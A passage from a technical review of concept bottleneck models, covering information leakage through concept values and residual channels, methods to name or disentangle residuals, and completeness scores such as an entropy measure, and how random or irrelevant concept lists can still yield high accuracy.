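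Saralajew and colleagues warn against treating 37.5% as a ceiling and call it the centre of a "reference band" with fuzzy edges. The annotations are noisy, and an image network may pick up differences of degree that yes-or-no annotations don't capture. The best possible accuracy from these annotations may also be higher than 37.5%, because the usual training split has only about 24 photographs per species for learning how 112 noisy answers relate to 200 species.

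An earlier experiment suggests that annotation noise explains part of the difference. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, trained an independent bottleneck model on per-image labels. Its accuracy was 47% with predicted concepts and 37% with the true ones. The label predictor never received predicted concepts during training, so it could not have learned a hidden code in them.

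The most likely explanation is that the detector averages out the crowdworkers' inconsistencies. A network trained on thousands of conflicting answers learns what people usually mark for a bird with a given appearance, which can indicate the species better than one person's answers. The majority vote used to produce the class-level labels works in a similar way. But the detector might instead identify the species first and then predict its typical features, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

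### Where the extra information is

Saralajew and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted linear probes to different parts of them to locate the extra information. One probe received the concept values that a user would see, another received those values rounded to yes or no, and a third received the embedding model's vectors. The table gives species accuracy in per cent.

| | Bottleneck, per-image labels | Embedding, per-image labels | Bottleneck, class-level labels | Embedding, class-level labels |
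|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 58.2 | 67.5 | 72.6 | 76.9 |
| Probe on concept vectors | – | 68.6 | – | 75.0 |
| Probe on concept values | 57.2 | 52.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| Probe on rounded values | 52.1 | 38.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

With per-image labels, a probe on the embedding model's vectors matches the model's own accuracy, so a weakness in the probing method is unlikely to explain the other probes' lower scores. A probe on the concept values a user sees scores 15 points lower, and rounding those values reduces its accuracy to 38.8%, about what the true annotations support. The information beyond the annotations is therefore in the vectors and in the fine gradations of the values.

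By contrast, a probe on the bottleneck model's rounded values still reached 52.1%, so most of the model's 21-point advantage over the true annotations remains after rounding. Its yes-or-no answers are more informative about the species than the crowdworkers' answers.

A second test limited how much of the image the detector could use. The researchers trained detectors on the class-level concept labels alone, with a separate scoring head for each concept. Each detector scored every concept at every location in a 224×224-pixel image and kept the concept's highest score. Its features came either from ResNet50, where each feature can draw on most or all of the image, or from BagNet, where each depends on one small patch. A linear probe then predicted the species from the frozen concept scores.

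| Network | Patch behind each feature | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from concept scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet50's concept scores comes from outside a local patch. When they trained BagNet-33 jointly on concept and species labels, the accuracy of predicting species from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

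But part of the fall from 72% to 43% probably reflects poorer concept detection, because a small patch can cut off a shape or a pattern. ResNet50 got about 5 of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph, and BagNet-33 got about 11 wrong. The researchers acknowledge that smaller patches make concept detection worse and that changing the network may alter more than the patch size.

They also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference. But the 43% comes from class-level labels, for which the true concepts allow 100% accuracy. The 37.5% reference is for per-image labels, with which the same kind of network reached only 25%. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the restricted network uses only what the concepts contain.

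The class-level labels that make CUB complete also seem to train detectors to respond to the wrong part of the bird. The researchers checked whether each concept's highest score fell near the correct part. For BagNet-33, it did for 80% of head concepts and 18% of body concepts with class-level labels, and for 59% and 46% with per-image labels. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and the species is a good clue to the colour of its belly, so a detector can predict belly colour from the head.

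In a final test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. The embedding model's value for that concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it half as much. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and a person reading the concept values would have had little indication of why.

### The case against leakage

The usual objection to leakage is that it defeats the purpose of a concept bottleneck. If the label predictor relies on information outside the concepts, a person reading the concept values can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Parisini and colleagues describe leakage as models exploiting unintended information and treat it as a threat to interpretability.

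Leakage can also make corrections harmful. In the Trigonometric task, a person who "corrects" soft values of 0.88 and 0.27 to 1 and 0 erases the information that determined the label, so the model has to guess. Similarly, in Zabounidis and colleagues' experiment with per-image labels on real photographs, replacing every predicted concept with its true value lowered accuracy by 10 points.

Some researchers also raise the safety concern that concept values carrying hidden information may carry misleading correlations too, which can fail on new kinds of data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but regards it as a problem with neural networks in general.

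### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that, when concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. The missing information, $I(Y;X\mid C)$, is by definition absent from the true concepts, so a label predictor can use it only if it reaches the predictor some other way. User studies suggest that people are unwilling to give up much accuracy for interpretability. If incomplete concept lists are the norm, researchers should therefore try to control leakage instead of eliminating it.

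The proposed kind of harmless leakage, called benign leakage, requires the representation of each concept to split into two parts. The concept-aligned part, $\bar{C}_i$, is what a person changes when correcting the concept. The residual, $R_i$, is everything else. Writing $R$ for all the residuals together and the subscript $-i$ for all concepts except $i$, the two conditions are

$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C),$$

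$$\text{localisation:}\quad I\big(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}\big) \approx I\big(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}\big).$$

Sufficiency means that the residuals contain all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localisation means that the part a person can correct for a concept adds as much information about the label as the true concept does, where the first amount is measured given everything else the model passes on and the second given the other concepts. If a residual also records wing colour, the value for "black wing" adds nothing to what the label predictor already has, so localisation fails if wing colour is useful for the task. The label predictor could ignore that value, and correcting it might have no effect.

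The localisation condition is too strict when a missing concept interacts with a listed one. Suppose that "red crown" is the only listed concept, the label is whether exactly one of crown and belly is red, and the two colours are independent and each red half the time. Let the residual hold only the belly colour, which is the ideal split between concept and residual. Crown colour gives 1 bit of information about the label when the belly colour is known, but 0 bits by itself. The two sides of the condition are therefore 1 and 0, so this ideal model fails it. Conditioning the right-hand side on the missing information too would fix this.

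To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for label errors that the model makes when it has the true value of every concept. In that situation the label predictor receives $C$ and $R$, and the lowest average error it can reach, measured by cross-entropy, is

$$H(Y\mid C,R) = H(Y\mid C) - I(Y;R\mid C).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can reduce the error only by increasing $I(Y;R\mid C)$, as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough and that correcting a concept leaves the residual unchanged. It therefore assumes a clean separation and doesn't establish localisation.

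The argument for localisation relies on neural networks tending to learn simple solutions. Using a true value that is already available should be simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga took a network with no penalty on concept errors and overwrote 22 of its units with the true concept values during training. The units came to track the concepts on their own, ranking a photograph with the concept above one without it 81% of the time on average.

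The main evidence comes from the hybrid model with 500 extra units on the shortened CUB list. With the new penalty, it was far more accurate than the independent bottleneck model and responded well to corrections. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected.

The two models also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, versus 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starting points and 2.0 for a hybrid trained without the penalty. But this comparison ignores the smaller weights, hundreds of which can together outweigh five large ones. The hybrid's 26-point advantage in accuracy suggests that its extra units considerably affect its predictions.

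Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are incomplete, no model's predictions can be fully explained, whether or not the model is leaky. This is the weakest point in the defence, because it confuses explaining the label with explaining the model's output. The 22 concepts in a hard bottleneck model don't cover everything that makes a bird a crow, but the model's prediction depends only on their values, so a reader can recompute it. A reader can't recompute the hybrid's prediction from its 22 concept values, so when the hybrid is right and the hard model is wrong, the concepts may not explain why.

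Benign leakage therefore makes a model accurate and correctable without making its predictions fully readable. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to add an observation to a model's assessment, but probably not for an auditor who needs to know the grounds for each decision. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but want researchers to identify its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

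Sufficiency also concerns whether the information is present, but a label predictor may be unable to use it on new cases. In the robot experiments, the concept vectors held information about unlisted foot shapes, but the label predictor often couldn't use it.

### Turning missing information into named concepts

One way to keep predictions readable is to find the missing information first and then name it. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced Res-CBM, a method for images embedded by CLIP, in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*. Each named concept is the embedding of a word, and its value measures how well the image matches that word. Res-CBM adds a few unnamed vectors and alternates between two training steps. The first step fits the label predictor using only the named concepts. The second freezes that part and trains the unnamed vectors to supply the missing information.

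The method then replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time. Each replacement starts near the average of the existing concepts, and training adjusts it both to improve predictions and to be close to words in a large list of candidates. One word found this way was "nectar", which helped separate honeybees from dragonflies.

The table compares accuracy before and after this process with that of a linear classifier on the full CLIP embedding. All figures are percentages.

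| Dataset | Initial concepts | After adding concepts | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| Fruit | 43.6 | 66.2 | 73.9 |
| CUB | 59.9 | 62.4 | 72.1 |

The method worked well for fruit but closed only a fifth of the gap on CUB. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words can't express the fine differences between bird species. The names also need some caution, because training pulls each new vector towards existing words without requiring an exact match, and the vector's value may therefore carry information that the word doesn't convey.

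### Keeping the residual separate from the concepts

Other methods leave the residual unnamed and try to keep it from duplicating the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, using the dataset's 20 broad categories as concepts. Each category contains five of the 100 classes, so guessing the class from the category alone is correct 20% of the time. The concepts are therefore very incomplete when measured by accuracy, even though they carry 4.3 of the label's 6.6 bits.

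One of their models had an ordinary residual, and another was trained with a penalty on the mutual information between the residual and the concepts. They estimated the mutual information by training a small network to predict the residual from the concepts. The penalty is large when the residual fits the concepts of its own image much better than those of other images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including for tests in which they gave the model another image's concepts or a random residual.

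| Model | Predicted concepts | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| Ordinary residual | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| Residual with the penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

The two residual models are equally accurate, and their accuracy is three times the 20% possible with the true concepts alone. But the ordinary model hardly uses its concepts, since replacing them with those of another image lowers its accuracy by only one point. The same change reduces the penalised model's accuracy to 8%. With a random residual, the penalised model is right 11% of the time, the same as the model that has only concepts. It also gains much more than the ordinary model when given the true concepts.

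A residual that is independent of the category could still record which of the category's five classes is in the image. For example, it might mean "the third class" in every category. Such a residual would complement the concepts very efficiently, but nobody could interpret it without knowing the category, and even knowing the category might not be enough.

With CUB's complete class-level labels, adding an ordinary residual raised accuracy with predicted concepts from 75% to 79% but lowered accuracy with true concepts from 99% to 93%. The model was still right 75% of the time when given another bird's concepts. The penalty reduced this to 19% and raised accuracy with true concepts to 96%, but accuracy with predicted concepts fell back to 76%.

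In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) call the duplication "concept-residual overlap" and extend the tests to CelebA and AwA2. They report that the penalty restores reliance on concepts without reducing accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, however, accuracy was 3 points lower on CUB and 5 points lower on the knee X-rays than with an ordinary residual.

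Marcou and colleagues take almost the opposite approach by using the dependence between residual and concepts. Their model treats concept and residual-unit scores as jointly normally distributed and estimates their covariance for each image. When a person corrects a concept, the model also shifts the residual units that vary with it. For one concept and one residual unit, the shift in the residual is the shift in the concept multiplied by their covariance and divided by the concept's variance. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5, raising the concept's score by 2 raises the residual's by 1.

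On the shortened CUB list, this model exceeded 90% accuracy when given all 22 true concepts, compared with 84.9% for a linear classifier on the true concepts alone. Its training included Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty on errors with true concepts. Without that penalty, a version with 500 residual units hardly responded to corrections, but a version with 20 units still responded.

### A small gap with an incomplete list

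Marcou and colleagues' results on the shortened AwA2 list show how much the accuracy gap can depend on the architecture. All the models below used the same photographs and the same nine concepts.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 76.2 | – |
| Hard bottleneck model | 68.2 | 24.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 91.9 | 0.6 |
| Model with 20 residual units | 91.8 | 0.7 |
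| Unconstrained network | 92.5 | – |

The unconstrained network is 16.3 points more accurate than predictions from the true concepts, and the residual model is 15.6 points more accurate than them, so the residual model trails the unconstrained network by 0.7 points. On the shortened CUB list, the residual model was 3.4 points more accurate than the unconstrained network.

A model with a large side channel and no concepts is an unconstrained network, so its gap and completeness are both zero. For models with a side channel, the gap mainly measures how well that channel works. Giving the model another image's concepts is a better way to test whether it uses the concepts, and concept-only accuracy better indicates whether they would be enough on their own.

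## Scores used to choose concept sets, and irrelevant words that pass them

Many recent concept bottleneck models, like that of Javadi and colleagues, replace human annotation with concepts written by a language model and scored by an image–text model such as CLIP. New concept lists take little effort to produce, so researchers want a score they can use to choose the best list before training a model on it.

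The same method can produce very different accuracy gaps on different datasets. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) applied it to video, using a vision-language model to name the objects and actions in a few training clips per class. On UCF101, a dataset of 101 human actions, its best standard model reached 98.0% accuracy, against 99.6% for the best unconstrained network. On Something-Something V2, which has classes such as "putting something onto something", the figures were 40.4% and 76.8%. Missing concepts may not explain all of the second gap, because the two models also process video differently.

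Researchers usually filter concept lists by simple rules on length and similarity. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), such rules cut five generated lists for CIFAR-100 from an average of about 26 concepts per class to 17. These rules don't test relevance, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* found "a Mohs hardness of 10", "loud, rasping voice" and "a trackpad or mouse" in published, already filtered lists for CUB's bird photographs. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a general list not written for the task gave 2.3 to 2.9 points higher accuracy than a list from a language model on each of four image networks.

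### Adding concepts until the set is complete

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) uses completeness to decide when a list of concepts is long enough. Its method, CT-CBM, starts from an unconstrained text classifier, such as the language model BERT trained to sort news by topic. It builds a bottleneck on the classifier's embedding, the list of numbers BERT computes for each text.

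A small language model names the topics in every text. CT-CBM then groups similar names, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both count as "supernatural entities", and each group becomes a candidate concept. It scores each candidate by multiplying two numbers, importance and identifiability. *Importance* measures how much the classifier relies on the concept's direction in the embedding. *Identifiability* measures how well a simple rule detects the concept. The rule marks the concept as present in the half of the texts that lie furthest along that direction.

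This rule penalises rare concepts. If a concept occurs in 5% of texts, marking half of all texts as positive gives a precision of at most 10%, so identifiability can't exceed 0.18 out of 1 even if the direction separates the texts perfectly. A rare concept that one class depends on may therefore enter the list late or not at all.

The selection loop begins with a small set that covers at least 99% of the training texts, meaning that nearly every text has at least one of the concepts. CT-CBM trains two models on this set. One predicts the label from the concepts alone, and the other also has a residual, a side channel from the embedding to the label. The loop stops when

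$$A_{\text{concepts}} \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,A_{\text{concepts + residual}},$$

where $A$ is task performance and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Otherwise, CT-CBM adds the next-best concept from each cluster of concepts that tend to occur together, and trains both models again. At the end it discards the residual.

The table gives results with BERT. The "all candidates" column is for C3M, an earlier method that keeps every candidate concept.

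| Dataset | Concepts kept | Unconstrained (%) | All candidates (%) | CT-CBM (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 12 of 41 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 0.4 |
| DBpedia | 18 of 63 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | −0.1 |
| Ledgar (legal clauses) | 13 of 78 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 96.1 | −0.5 |
| Medical Abstracts | 15 of 57 | 62.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 6.0 |
| Movie Genre | 14 of 68 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 92.7 | −1.0 |

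On four datasets, fewer than a third of the candidates were enough to match or nearly match the unconstrained classifier. The exception is Medical Abstracts, where CT-CBM treated 15 concepts as complete although they left a gap of 6 points, or 2.6 points with a larger language model in place of BERT.

The stopping rule allows this because it compares the concept model with its own residual version, not with the original classifier. The concept model's accuracy of 56.7% is only 90% of the original classifier's 62.7%, so it would have failed the same test against that classifier. Stopping early didn't cause the gap, since using all 57 candidates gave the same accuracy. The candidates may lack something that distinguishes the abstracts, or training the model to detect concepts may lower its accuracy on the labels.

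### An entropy score

CT-CBM has to train models to find out whether a set is complete. Tapli and colleagues propose a score that needs only an image–text model, as part of a set of methods called CBM-Suite. For each image, they compute its similarity to every concept phrase, standardise the values and keep the 100 highest. They convert these values $s_k$ into proportions that add up to 1 and take the entropy:

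$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The list's score is the average $H$ over all images, and lower is better. $H$ is near 0 when one concept matches an image far better than the rest, and rises to $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ when all 100 match equally well. A second version averages the similarities within each class before computing the entropy, so it does use the labels.

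Tapli and colleagues compared relevant concepts with two lists unrelated to the images. One contained words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio", and the other 2,500 random strings, such as "gsankm". The table gives the first version of the score for two image–text models, SAIL and CLIP. ImageNet100 has photographs of 100 kinds of object, and Places365 has 365 kinds of scene.

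| Concept list | ImageNet100, SAIL | CUB, SAIL | Places365, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | Places365, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 | 4.479 | 4.456 | 4.482 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 | 4.480 | 4.422 | 4.472 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 | 4.555 | 4.542 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the relevant lists clearly score best. On ImageNet100, their entropy is 3.66, equivalent to about 39 concepts matching equally well, compared with 90 for the Roman law list. But with CLIP, the Roman law list ties with the relevant concepts on ImageNet100 and scores better on the other two datasets. Across all four image–text models in the study, Roman law scored better in 4 of 12 comparisons. Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as clear and consistent, which is true for SAIL but overstates the results for CLIP.

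They also tested whether the score can clean up a list of concepts. They mixed CUB attributes with random strings, three attributes to each string, and repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. These figures are puzzling, because random strings made up a quarter of the list, so random removal should pick them about 25% of the time. If the percentages mean what the paper states, guided removal took out fewer random strings than chance would. They may instead be the share of the random strings that had been removed by the end, in which case more than four fifths remained. They tracked entropy but didn't measure how the removals affected task accuracy.

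A more basic problem is that low entropy and completeness are different properties. Suppose there are four bird species, two black and two red, and the list has only "black" and "red". Each bird matches one concept, so the entropy is close to 0, but the list can't separate the two black species or the two red ones. Adding "curved beak", which is true of one species of each colour, makes the list complete. But half the birds now match two concepts equally well, so the average entropy rises to about 0.35, which is a worse score. The score may still help to reject lists of nonsense, which is how Tapli and colleagues mainly test it.

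### Why meaningless words give high accuracy

Tapli and colleagues found that a common type of bottleneck model exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with either Roman law terms or random strings as its concepts. They call the cause the *linearity problem*. In many models built on image–text scores, the concept detector is a linear layer on top of the features of an existing image network, and the label predictor is linear too. If $z$ is the list of $d$ features, $W_c$ the detector's weights and $W_f$ the label predictor's weights, the class scores are

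$$W_f\,(W_c\,z) = (W_f W_c)\,z = W z,$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the image features. Suppose there are two features, and the best classifier for some class uses the score $3z_1 - z_2$. Let the two concepts be random strings whose values happen to be $a = z_1 + z_2$ and $b = z_1 - z_2$. The label predictor can then use $a + 2b$, which equals $3z_1 - z_2$. The strings mean nothing, but their values contain both features, and the label predictor can undo the mixing.

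If $d$ of the concept directions are linearly independent, where $d$ is the number of features, a suitable $W_f$ exists for every $W$. The random list had 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, the image network in this experiment. A completeness score computed from the concept values would be at its maximum for any list of words that meets this condition, just as it is for enough random directions inside a network.

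Tapli and colleagues write that the collapse makes the model's behaviour independent of the concept set. That holds only for long lists. With $k$ concepts and $k < d$, the classifier can use only combinations of $k$ directions, and the choice of directions matters. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how the restriction loosens as the list grows. They draw the detector's weights at random and ask how closely the best label predictor can imitate a given linear classifier with weights $w$. The expected squared error is at most

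$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k<d, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ for } k \ge d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. If the features vary equally in all directions, half as many random concepts as features lose on average no more than half of the variance of the class score. Accuracy can fall much less than that.

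Far fewer directions are needed when training can choose them. AG News has four topics, so a linear classifier's decision depends on three differences between class scores, and three suitable directions can reproduce it. CT-CBM ends with 12 directions on this dataset and trains them jointly with the label predictor. If the detector passes on its raw scores, these 12 values are more than enough to reproduce the original classifier, whatever the concepts are called, and only the penalty on concept errors discourages this. Passing CT-CBM's stopping rule is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts are complete. A run with deliberately wrong concept annotations would show how much the names contribute.

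### Adding a non-linear layer

Tapli and colleagues avoid this algebraic result by replacing the linear detector with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The detector still learns to reproduce the image–text similarities. On ImageNet100, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered the nonlinear model's accuracy by roughly 25 points but made almost no difference to the linear model. Results with random strings also varied much more between runs.

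The change lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant. Tapli and colleagues recover part of the lost accuracy through distillation, which also trains the label predictor to match the class scores of a linear classifier trained directly on the image features.

| Model on ImageNet100, relevant concepts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the image features | 91.3 |
| Linear detector | 88.0 |
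| Linear detector, with distillation | 90.4 |
| Non-linear detector | 82.3 |
| Non-linear detector, with distillation | 85.6 |

Even after the fix, random strings gave roughly 60% accuracy on 100 classes, where guessing gives 1%. The ReLU doesn't ensure that accuracy depends on which words are used. In SAIL, the similarities that the detector approximates are linear functions of the image embedding. If the detector matched them perfectly for 2,500 varied strings, its output would be a linear transformation of that embedding, which a linear layer could reverse as before. The 25-point drop seems to depend on the detector approximating these similarities poorly for random strings, so a better detector might make the drop smaller.

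### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts each class can use. Their *number of effective concepts*, or NEC, is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the label predictor. Undoing a random mixture generally takes many weights per class, so a low NEC should reduce accuracy more with meaningless concepts than with relevant ones. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which leaves few enough concepts per class for a person to read.

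Their own model, VLG-CBM, takes its concept labels from an object detector that searches the training images for each phrase, and it drops phrases the detector never finds. They compared it with LF-CBM and LaBo, two earlier models that use CLIP similarities, and with a concept layer of untrained random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5. The results in the first four columns were obtained with a CLIP image network, and those in the last with a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise the CUB species.

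| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB | CUB, bird-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6 | 29.5 | 18.0 | 25.4 | 68.9 |
| LF-CBM | 84.1 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 31.4 | 53.5 |
| LaBo | 78.7 | 44.8 | 24.3 | 42.0 | – |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 | 65.7 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 75.8 |

With the CLIP network, the limit works as intended, and random weights do worst in all four columns. But in the last column, which uses a bird-trained network, random directions beat LF-CBM by 15 points and trail VLG-CBM by only 7, although each species uses just five of them on average. This is probably because the network has already arranged its features by species, so almost any direction separates some species from others. A low NEC therefore doesn't rule out meaningless concepts when the image network has already learned the task.

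The limit has to apply during training. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in models trained without the limit. On CUB, this changed 49% of LF-CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. So a list of a model's top five concepts can leave out much of what determines its answer.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, point out that harder tasks need more concepts, which makes it difficult to keep their number under a fixed limit. They arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own short list of concepts, so a photograph of a cat should no longer depend on vehicle concepts such as "doors". They report the same accuracy as a single flat list with the same total number of concepts.

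Other work shortens the list of concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) selects the concepts that best reconstruct the image features. This gave higher accuracy than random selection, and the advantage was largest for short lists. Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, accuracy hardly improved beyond 300 concepts, and the number needed didn't depend on the number of classes. That would make sense if accuracy depends on how much of the feature space the concepts span. In *AnyBottle*, 27 concepts or fewer were enough for 90% of the full model's accuracy on three datasets. One of these, Imagenette, has only ten classes, so nine well-chosen directions could in principle reproduce a linear classifier exactly.

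### Do the scores predict accuracy?

No published study appears to have measured completeness scores and accuracy gaps across many tasks and tested whether one predicts the other. The available evidence is indirect and mostly discouraging.

Tapli and colleagues don't report a correlation between their entropy score and accuracy, but their results allow two rough comparisons. With relevant concepts on ImageNet100, SAIL has by far the best entropy of the four image–text models but gave the lowest accuracy with all four image networks tested. However, Tapli and colleagues warn that scores from different image–text models aren't comparable. Within SAIL, entropy is better on Places365 than on ImageNet100 (3.08 against 3.66), but the distilled models trail the linear classifier by 11.9 points on Places365 and only 5.8 on ImageNet100. Two datasets can't establish a trend, but they show that better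 entropy can come with a wider accuracy gap.

*Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) uses a version of Yeh and colleagues' score to compare predictions from concept values with predictions from the model's full internal representation. The scores were 0.97 on handwritten digits that arrive in stages, 0.93 on chest X-rays and 0.92 on rotated digits, where open-topped fours and nearly vertical sevens had almost the same concept values. The paper treats the shortfall from 1 as the accuracy loss, so the score describes a loss that has already been measured and can't independently predict it. Galliamov and colleagues propose measuring the quality of a concept set by the area under the curve of accuracy as a person corrects more concepts. This measure has the same limitation, because computing it requires a trained model and the true annotations.

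*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* comes closest to a direct test. It trained 75 models, using five methods on three datasets with five runs of each. Every method used the same concept names on a given dataset, so the completeness of the list was fixed and only the models differed. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, the label is whether the object is a red pill, and the list includes "red object" and "pill shaped object", so it is complete. Even so, the label score (F1, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.52 for VLG-CBM to 0.99 for an ordinary bottleneck model trained on the true annotations. On CUB, with the usual 112 concepts, it ranged from 0.27 for LaBo to 0.69 for the ordinary model.

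A model could also predict labels accurately without detecting concepts well. On Shapes3D, LF-CBM had a label score of 0.96 but a concept detection score of 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary model.

Across the 75 models, the same study found a rank correlation of 0.64 between the label score and leakage, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.97 on CUB and absent on the other two datasets. Part of the correlation comes from how leakage is measured. The measure is how much better predicted concepts are than true ones at predicting the label, so a model that predicts labels poorly can't score high on it. The CUB figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's averages, where LF-CBM has the second-highest label score and nearly the lowest leakage. The study didn't vary the completeness of the concept lists, so its results don't show how much accuracy a more complete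 list would have added.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a design better suited to that question because it changes only the concept list, keeping the VLG-CBM training procedure and the NEC limit fixed. Repeating this with many lists, some of them meaningless, and scoring each list before training would test the scores directly.
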